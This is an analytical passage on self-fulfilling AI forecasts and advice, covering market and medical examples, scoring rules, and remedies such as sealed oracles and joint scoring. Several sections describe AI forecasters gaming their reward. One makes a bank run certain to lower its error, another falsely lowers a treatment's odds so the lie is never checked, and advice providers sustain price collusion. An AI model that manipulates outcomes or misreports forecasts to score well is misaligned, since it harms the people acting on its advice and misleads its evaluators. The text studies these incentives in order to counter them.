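Jim Cramer's stock tips on his television show *Mad Money* are a clearer case. The show airs at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange closes. In *Market Madness?* (2009), Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams studied his first-time "buy" recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006. By the next morning, the recommended shares had risen 3.38% more than shares of similar size and valuation. The figure was 6.69% for the smallest companies and 0.67% for the largest. CNBC usually taped the show before broadcasting it, but prices moved during the broadcast and not during the taping. This suggests that viewers caused the jump, not news that Cramer was reacting to.

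Among companies with no other news, the overnight gain averaged 3.8%, but only 1.1% was left after 50 days. The tips would have impressed an evaluator who graded them the next morning, but a viewer who bought at that morning's price would have lost about 2.6% relative to similar shares. Engelberg and colleagues found little evidence that Cramer could pick stocks. Short-selling was unusually high the next day, so some traders evidently recognized the mispricing. But the shares that jumped most also tended to become the most expensive to borrow, which made betting against them costly.

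The later published version, also called *Market Madness?*, reports only weak price effects for Cramer's "sell" recommendations. This makes sense because ordinary viewers can buy any share but can easily sell only the ones they own.

A reversal happens only if someone gains by pulling the outcome back. Arbitrageurs do this for share prices, but nobody does it for a bank that has failed and sold its assets. Countries that all adopted an inferior technical standard also stay with it, because each would lose by switching alone. Even a share price can stay too high as long as new followers keep arriving. The lack of a reversal is therefore weak evidence against coordination, especially where people gain by acting alike.

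### Penetration

If a model hasn't changed but becomes more accurate as more people use it, its followers may be responsible. Take the earlier share worth 100, with a forecast of 110, and suppose that followers respond four times as strongly as arbitrageurs when every investor uses the chatbot. If their response is proportional to their number, the measured error falls like this:

| Share of investors using the chatbot | Feedback strength ε | Measured error |
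|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 7.1 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 2 |

Most of the improvement comes early, so an evaluator who starts measuring when half the market already uses the chatbot will miss most of it. If the forecast were self-defeating, its error would instead rise with the number of users.

Television ratings allow a test of this kind for Cramer's stock tips, because they show how many people saw each one. On average, about 141,000 households with incomes above $60,000 watched. When about 34,000 more of them watched, the overnight price jump was more than 0.8 percentage points larger. The number of low-income viewers made no difference, presumably because they had less money to invest. Evaluators should therefore measure how much money people invest on a chatbot's advice, as well as how many people follow it. Audiences may have been larger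 on days when investors were already eager to buy, so audience size may not explain the whole difference in price jumps.

People may also choose a model because it already works well where they live. To check for this, the evaluator can score the model's forecasts of something its users can't affect, such as the weather. If those forecasts are also better where the model is popular, the places probably differ in how predictable they are.

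Another remedy is to find a reason for adoption that is unrelated to local conditions. Calder-Wang and Kim, for example, predicted whether a building would adopt pricing software from how common the software was in other cities where the building's management company operated. For chatbots, an evaluator could compare countries where the same phone maker has set different assistants as the default.

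### Logged predictions

Records of individual predictions allow a more precise test. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider data with three entries for each case: its features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. They want to estimate

E[Y | X, do(Ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for cases with features X if someone set the prediction to Ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. For a home, X could be its size, Ŷ its published valuation and Y its sale price. The expression then gives the average price that homes of a given size would sell for if their valuation were $440,000 instead of $400,000. An evaluator who knew it could calculate the feedback strength and estimate the effects of a new model before anyone used it.

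You can't tell from ordinary records how much predictions affect outcomes if the model is *deterministic*, meaning that it always makes the same prediction from the same features. Suppose a website values every home at $4,000 per square meter, and every home sells for exactly that. Buyers may care only about size, or they may pay whatever the valuation is. Any mixture of the two fits the records equally well, however many sales they include, because homes of the same size always have the same valuation.

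Including logged predictions in the analysis can even make it less accurate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated such a case with 200,000 records. The analysis attributed the whole outcome to the predictions, and it was worse at anticipating the effects of a new model than an analysis that left the predictions out. The researchers identify three conditions under which the effect of predictions on outcomes can be recovered.

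One is randomness in the predictions, so that similar homes get different valuations. The randomness may have another purpose, such as protecting people's privacy, and a small amount was enough in the simulations. But the evaluator can draw conclusions only about predictions that the old model might have made. If the noise never exceeds $5,000, the evaluator can't learn from the records what happens when a valuation rises by $40,000.

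A chatbot's answers also vary at random, but this variation is less useful for measuring how its advice affects a market price. If the chatbot recommends a stock in 75% of chats and a million users ask about it each day, almost exactly 75% of them will get that recommendation every day. The records then contain no prices from days when only 50% got it.

An evaluator can also recover the effect if the model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model *overparameterized*. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ, with α and β unknown, and the model predicts ŷ = x + 0.1x². If the observed outcomes follow x + 0.05x², the curved part can come only from the prediction, so β is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. That leaves 0.5 for α. This works only if the direct effect of x is a straight line. If it is curved too, the evaluator will credit the prediction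 with an effect it didn't have.

Finally, predictions may come in a few categories. Suppose a model recommends "buy" for shares that it scores above 0.50 and "hold" for the rest. Shares with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 should be nearly identical apart from the label. If the shares scored 0.49 rise by 0.4% and those scored 0.51 rise by 1.2%, the "buy" label probably added 0.8 percentage points. To apply that figure to shares with much higher or lower scores, the evaluator must assume that the label has the same effect on them.

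All three methods can mislead when cases affect one another, as they often do in markets. They also need records that rarely exist. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge developers to log predictions alongside outcomes, which for a chatbot would mean keeping the answers users received.

### When test users differ from everyone else

Data from a model's first users can be a misleading guide to how everyone else will react. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how much worse a model can perform in the whole population than in the sample used to train it. In the worst case, people in the sample respond to the predictions by fulfilling them, but the population responds by doing the opposite. For example, a company might test a routing app on drivers in San Francisco, who trust it and behave as it predicts, then release it across the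 Bay Area and find that drivers there do the reverse.

The feedback strength ε might be 0.5 among the test users and −0.5 in the population. A forecast with a true error of 10 would then have a measured error of 5 in the test and 15 after release.

The limits get looser as more of the sample reacts, so the more a model changes the people it learns from, the less reliably it can learn about others. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them had a change in at least one recorded characteristic, which the researchers treated as a reaction to a model's predictions. With 95% confidence, the model's error in the population could exceed its error in the sample by at most 0.30, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.69. Reactions accounted for 0.29 of this and the limited sample size for 0.01.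 The 0.30 is a worst-case limit, so the actual gap could be much smaller.

One recommended approach is to use the version of the model trained before anyone reacted, and to estimate from the sample what share of the population will react. Knowing that share isn't enough to tell whether people will move toward the forecast or away from it.

### Pooled information or collusion?

Researchers use structural tests to work out which kinds of behavior could have produced the observed prices. Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test, for example, compared two models of how landlords set rents. But pooled data can change rents without collusion, and outsiders usually can't see what information each landlord had.

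Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, deal with this by using *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which extends correlated equilibrium to cases where the players are also uncertain about the world, such as the level of demand. In such an equilibrium, no landlord can expect to gain by departing from a recommended rent, given what the recommendation reveals. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that these equilibria are exactly the outcomes that independent sellers could reach under some arrangement of private and shared information. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know which data the software pooled.

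Suppose an apartment costs a landlord $1,000 a month. Nobody would rent it for more than $1,800 in bad months or $2,200 in good ones, and good and bad months are equally common. With a straight-line demand curve, the most profitable rent is halfway between the cost and that maximum. A landlord who can't tell good months from bad charges $1,500. A landlord who can always tell them apart charges $1,400 in bad months and $1,600 in good ones. A landlord with partial information charges rents between $1,400 and $1,600, but the average rent is $1,500 in every case.

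If rents average $1,600 instead, better information can't be the reason. Either the apartment really costs $1,200 a month, or landlords aren't each maximizing their own monthly profit. Calder-Wang and colleagues similarly work backward from rents to the range of costs consistent with independent pricing. They also require landlords' expectations to be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the true values, which means that the expectations have the same average but are less spread out. Well-founded expectations meet this condition, but landlords who are too optimistic every month do not.

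The study is meant to separate a "gray zone" of rents that more precise information could explain from rents so high that they would require landlords to punish each other's price cuts. It was still a preliminary draft in January 2026.

The result depends on what counts as a cost. An article on PYMNTS points out that a landlord who rents out an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it later at a higher price. If that chance is worth $200 a month, the true cost in the example is $1,200, and independent landlords would charge $1,600 on average.

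An evaluator can also examine one landlord at a time. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* relates these equilibria to *swap regret*, which is how much a seller could have gained by consistently replacing one price with another. For the earlier landlords whose software recommended $30 too much, the evaluator would look at all the months with a rent of $1,550 and find that $1,520 would have earned more. This shows that the landlords followed advice against their own interests, but not whether the cause was collusion or a software error.

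Neither test can detect self-fulfilling advice like that in the fund example, because following the coin-tossing chatbot was a correlated equilibrium and left investors with no regret. The tests can distinguish pooled information from collusion, but they can't distinguish a well-informed adviser from an ignorant one that everybody follows.

### A medical model that stays accurate by doing harm

Accuracy that holds up after release can even be a sign of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts six-month survival and treats only patients with a good forecast. The model gives a poor forecast to patients with fast-growing tumors, which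 respond best to radiotherapy.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumors:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumors, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

*AUC*, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more of the patients with poor forecasts die.

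A higher AUC can also be good news, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Patients treated before | Patients treated now | A rise in AUC means the change was |
|---|---|---|
| All | Those with a good forecast | Harmful |
| None | Those with a good forecast | Beneficial |
| All | Those at high risk | Beneficial |
| None | Those at high risk | Harmful |

A fall in AUC means the opposite in each case. For example, if doctors start giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model looks less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks. These rules hold for a simplified setting in which the model divides patients into two groups and doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

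Checking *calibration* (whether predicted probabilities match actual rates) would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors but only 20% of those patients now survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Such a model has therefore been useless for treatment decisions. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

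Some self-fulfilling prophecies affect how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these *operative* and calls those that change the outcome *transformative*. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient dies whether or not they would have survived on it, and the records look the same in both cases.

Such a gap in the records can persist while medicine improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the machines improve enough to save some of the excluded patients, nobody will notice, because none of those patients receive the treatment. Comparing patients just below the 10% cutoff with those just above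 it would show whether ECMO helps near the cutoff, but would provide little evidence about patients with much lower predicted chances.

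## What rewards self-fulfilling advice, and what could reduce it

Suppose a chatbot forecasts whether start-ups will survive their first year, and lenders act on its forecasts. If it gives start-ups a 60% chance, lenders fund them and 60% survive. If it gives them no chance, nobody lends and they all fail. Both forecasts are exactly right, but they get different scores:

| Forecast of survival | Start-ups that survive, out of 100 | Average squared error |
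|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A developer who keeps the version with the lower error will keep the one that ruins every start-up. Checking calibration wouldn't help, because both versions are perfectly calibrated.

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected error is

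(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally a forecaster can't change q, so the best choice is p = q. But if the forecast moves q, the forecaster can also lower the error by making the event more predictable, which means pushing it closer to certain to happen or certain not to.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

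Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability p of a bank run. Because readers react, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run each produce exactly that chance, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But under the formula, forecasting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected error, 0.054. That forecast makes the actual probability of a run 94.6%, so it is slightly wrong and very likely to destroy the bank.

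Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when only one forecast would come true. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For yes-or-no questions, they found special scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the resulting probability as an evaluator wants. These rules are hard to use. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the resulting probability by up to one point, and the evaluator wants the two to be within one percentage point of each other. The rule would have to penalize a mistake near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even where the rules work, they favor either the highest or the lowest of the self-fulfilling forecasts, regardless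 of which outcome is better for people.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation in that model.

Another approach, used in ordinary retraining, is to fit the forecast to past outcomes, which it can no longer change. This removes the reward for making events predictable, but the final forecast still depends on the initial one. If a chatbot initially gave every start-up no chance of success and that forecast caused them all to fail, retraining would leave the forecast unchanged.

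A forecaster could also report every self-fulfilling answer instead of choosing one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) develops a method for reporting a set of values, which shrinks to a single estimate when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. For the start-ups, the set would include 0% and 60%. That would show lenders that the outcome depends on them, but they would still have to guess what other lenders will do.

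### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turn the sealed forecast into a training method. Their system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Users see all the other answers, but those earn no score. To score well, the AI must give the answer that would be right if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts because what happens after people read an answer has no effect on the AI's reward.

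Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of the profit it would have made with a hidden forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast the hidden profits almost perfectly, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with a hidden forecast got a public forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

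This method estimates the fundamental, which isn't always what users need. A driver wants to know how busy a road will be after everyone has seen the forecast. But for warnings, the fundamental is the right thing to estimate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should defeat themselves. If a warning leads people to prevent an accident, it looks wrong in the public record, though the same forecast would have scored well if it had been hidden.

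The method needs outcomes that a computer can check without human help. A hidden forecast about a medical treatment, for example, can't be scored unless somebody gives the treatment. As with any sealed forecast, people may also follow similar advice from other models. Preventing this would require that nobody ask a second AI the same question after an answer is hidden, which is very hard to ensure when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

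This method also doesn't guarantee the better outcome. If lenders would fund start-ups without any forecast, the forecast that assumes nobody will read it is 60%, and publishing it does no harm. If they would lend only after an encouraging forecast, that forecast is 0%, and publishing it keeps them from lending. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that hides answers only inside the AI's planning model, so users can see every answer. But the AI then needs a good model of what would happen if nobody read them.

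### Forecasts that depend on what people do

An adviser can also forecast what will happen under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified Covid example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose there will be many cases unless officials impose social distancing, and they impose it whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. No single forecast can then be right, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever officials do.

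For the fund in the earlier example, the equivalent is "the fund will survive if fewer than 60% of investors withdraw." Publishing this doesn't make it less true, but each investor still needs to know how many others will withdraw and can't learn that from the forecast.

Conditional forecasts also give advisers a new way to cheat. Suppose treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B works 25% of the time. If the adviser is honest, patients choose A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser falsely gives A a 20% chance, patients choose B. The honest forecast for B has an expected squared error of only 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie about A because nobody tries that treatment. Boeken and colleagues, who adapted this example from work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such manipulation in general.

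They offer two fixes. An evaluator can reward the adviser mainly for how well the user does, with an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse recommendation score higher. This would favor the 60% forecast for start-ups, but the evaluator has to know what users value and how much better the best option is. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate the unavoidable randomness in the outcomes and subtract it from the error. Forecasts of 60% and 0% would then both score about zero, so the adviser would no longer be rewarded for choosing the forecast that ruins the start-ups, though it would still have no incentive to choose the one that saves them.

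*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring each forecaster on its accuracy minus its rivals' accuracy. If a lie steers users to a more predictable option, all the forecasters find that option easier to predict, so the one that lied gains nothing. Hudson tested this on small neural networks advising a simulated user choosing among eight options. The user's results kept improving when the networks competed. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the options the user chose but less accurate about the options overall, and the user's results stopped improving.

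The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If two chatbots shared a false belief, they would get equal scores, and the scoring would give neither an incentive to change. It is also unclear how strongly these results apply to current chatbots, because Hudson used small networks rather than language models, as did Armstrong and O'Rourke. Hudson suggests that economic competition could favor manipulative forecasts even if developers never train for them. This could happen if users keep moving to whichever chatbot has the best public record.

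### When providers compete for their users' benefit

Real companies don't normally compete under Hudson's scoring rule. *Who Is Really Playing?* models a few AI providers whose users meet in many small games and always follow their provider's instructions. Each provider tries to maximize its own users' payoffs.

One of the games is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two people does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both cooperate, each loses 2, and if both defect, each loses 4. If only one defects, that person loses nothing and the other loses 5. Suppose one provider has 90% of the users and its rival has 10%. The large provider tells its users to cooperate because they mostly meet each other, while the small one tells its users to defect because they mostly meet cooperators. Users do better with the small provider, losing 0.4 on average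 instead of 2.3.

In a coordination game, users do better with the large provider. Suppose three people each choose between two options, and those in the majority share a prize of 100. Each provider picks one option at random for all its users. With the same market shares, the large provider's users get about 34.7 on average and the small provider's users get 21.3. People who can switch would have a good reason to join the large provider even if its advice is no better informed. The model keeps market shares fixed, but this incentive could lead more people to rely on one source over time.

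If the games repeat, providers that care enough about the future can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum its rivals could force on it. They don't have to communicate or know which provider advised whom, because they can watch overall behavior and punish deviations. The result could be cooperation that helps everyone, or high prices that help sellers at their customers' expense. The paper describes a possible future and doesn't claim that current chatbots behave this way.

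### Advisers who compensate for the AI

Advisers who know what estimate a chatbot will give can shift their own advice in the opposite direction. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, calculate how large that shift should be. Suppose clients start with an estimate of 100, their adviser wants them to settle on 100, and the chatbot's estimate is 110. Clients give equal weight to their own estimate, the adviser's and, if they consult it, the chatbot's.

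If every client asks the chatbot, the adviser should say 90, which makes the average exactly 100. If only half ask, the best single number to give is about 96.9. Clients who ask the chatbot end up at 102.3, and the others at 98.5. With these weights, the adviser's expected squared error is highest when 60% of clients ask the chatbot.

Compensating can weaken a chatbot's influence, but it means deliberately giving some clients a wrong number. The adviser may also be steering them toward a target that isn't in their interest.

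Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version in a forecasting game with 69 people. The average error was 24.9 when one recommendation offset the other's mistake and 30.3 when it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the benefit could be due to chance. The researchers also worked out the offsetting recommendation from the correct answer, which a real adviser wouldn't know.

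### Using several models

Using several models helps if their advice is independent. In the fund example, 70% of investors follow advice, and the fund fails if 60% withdraw. If all the followers use one chatbot that picks "withdraw" or "stay" at random with equal odds, a run happens half the time. If they are split equally among three chatbots that each pick independently, a run happens only when all three recommend withdrawing, which is one time in eight.

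Investors also have less reason to follow the advice. An investor whose chatbot says "withdraw" knows there is only a 25% chance that the other two chatbots will both say the same. Withdrawing is the better choice only if the chance of a run is above one third, so this investor should stay.

Even slight correlation between the chatbots undoes this protection. If the three share a coin toss more than one time in nine, the chance that the other two both match a given chatbot's advice rises above one third, and withdrawing becomes worthwhile again. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so adding more companies may not be enough.

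### Varying the answers

A single chatbot could instead toss a separate coin for each user. About half of the followers, or 35% of all investors, would then withdraw, and the fund would survive. The same method would split drivers evenly between two identical roads.

But the answers have to vary a lot. If 90% of followers hear "withdraw," 63% of investors leave and the fund fails. Randomizing also makes advice worse when one option is better, so it suits choices between equally good restaurants but not between drug doses. In the minority game described earlier, private random numbers made AI agents less alike but didn't stop the larger group from losing.

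Personalized answers can still coordinate people because they may all be biased in the same direction, as with individual pricing advice. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people also give more weight to an AI that they believe has private information about them. Personalization could therefore make answers more varied while also making users more likely to follow them.

### Saying how many people got the same advice

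A chatbot could tell users how many others have received the same recommendation. This should make people less likely to treat repeated advice as confirmation that it is right. It could also help spread drivers across roads, although a similar warning backfired with AI agents in the road experiment described earlier.

Disclosing how many people received the same advice could be disastrous in a bank run. Learning that 70 percent of investors have been told to withdraw is a much better reason to withdraw than the original advice. Providers should therefore disclose these numbers when people gain by spreading out, and be careful about disclosing them when people gain by acting alike.

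### Limiting shared data

Limits on the data that advisers share, like those in the RealPage settlement, can keep an adviser's recent recommendations from influencing its next ones. But they don't remove the effects of older advice, and the same information can still reach models through public sources. They can also make decisions worse, because shared information usually improves them, as Svensson showed for Morris and Shin's model. Restrictions are probably best limited to data about competitors' current choices, which are most likely to reflect the adviser's own influence.

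### Asking people to decide first

People who form their own judgment before seeing advice have something to compare it with. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants made a forecast, saw recommendations labeled as coming from two AI systems, and then made a final forecast. On average, they gave their initial forecast 35% of the weight in the final one. Everyone made an initial forecast, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so made them rely less on the AI.

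Keeping 35% of an independent judgment still leaves a crowd very dependent on the AI. Suppose everyone gives 35% of the weight to their own estimate and 65% to the same AI answer, and all these estimates are equally accurate with unrelated errors. The correlation between two people's final estimates is

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.78

By the earlier formula, even a very large crowd then provides only about as much information as 1.3 independent estimates. Recording everyone's initial judgment and averaging those separately would be better. A hiring panel, for example, could collect each member's ranking before anyone sees the software's. This works only if the members have some information of their own, and they may not want to take the time.

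### When coordination is worth keeping

Some self-fulfilling advice is useful because any shared choice is better than none, as when two people need a place to meet. Randomizing the answer or sending them to different chatbots would only make it harder for them to find each other.

Advice can also help people reach the better of two stable outcomes, as "stay" does in the fund example. In the prisoner's dilemma, shared advice can produce cooperation that independent players wouldn't reach. The average loss across all users of both providers is about 2.1, compared with 4 if everyone defects.

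An evaluator deciding whether to keep such coordination should compare the outcome with what would happen under different common advice and under none. The comparison has to include people who never asked for the advice. For example, higher rents may benefit every landlord who uses the same software, but tenants have to pay them.

The adviser still needs to know something about the world. Advice to stay helps investors only if the fund's assets will pay out when they wait. If the assets are worthless, those who follow the advice will lose their money no matter how many others stay.
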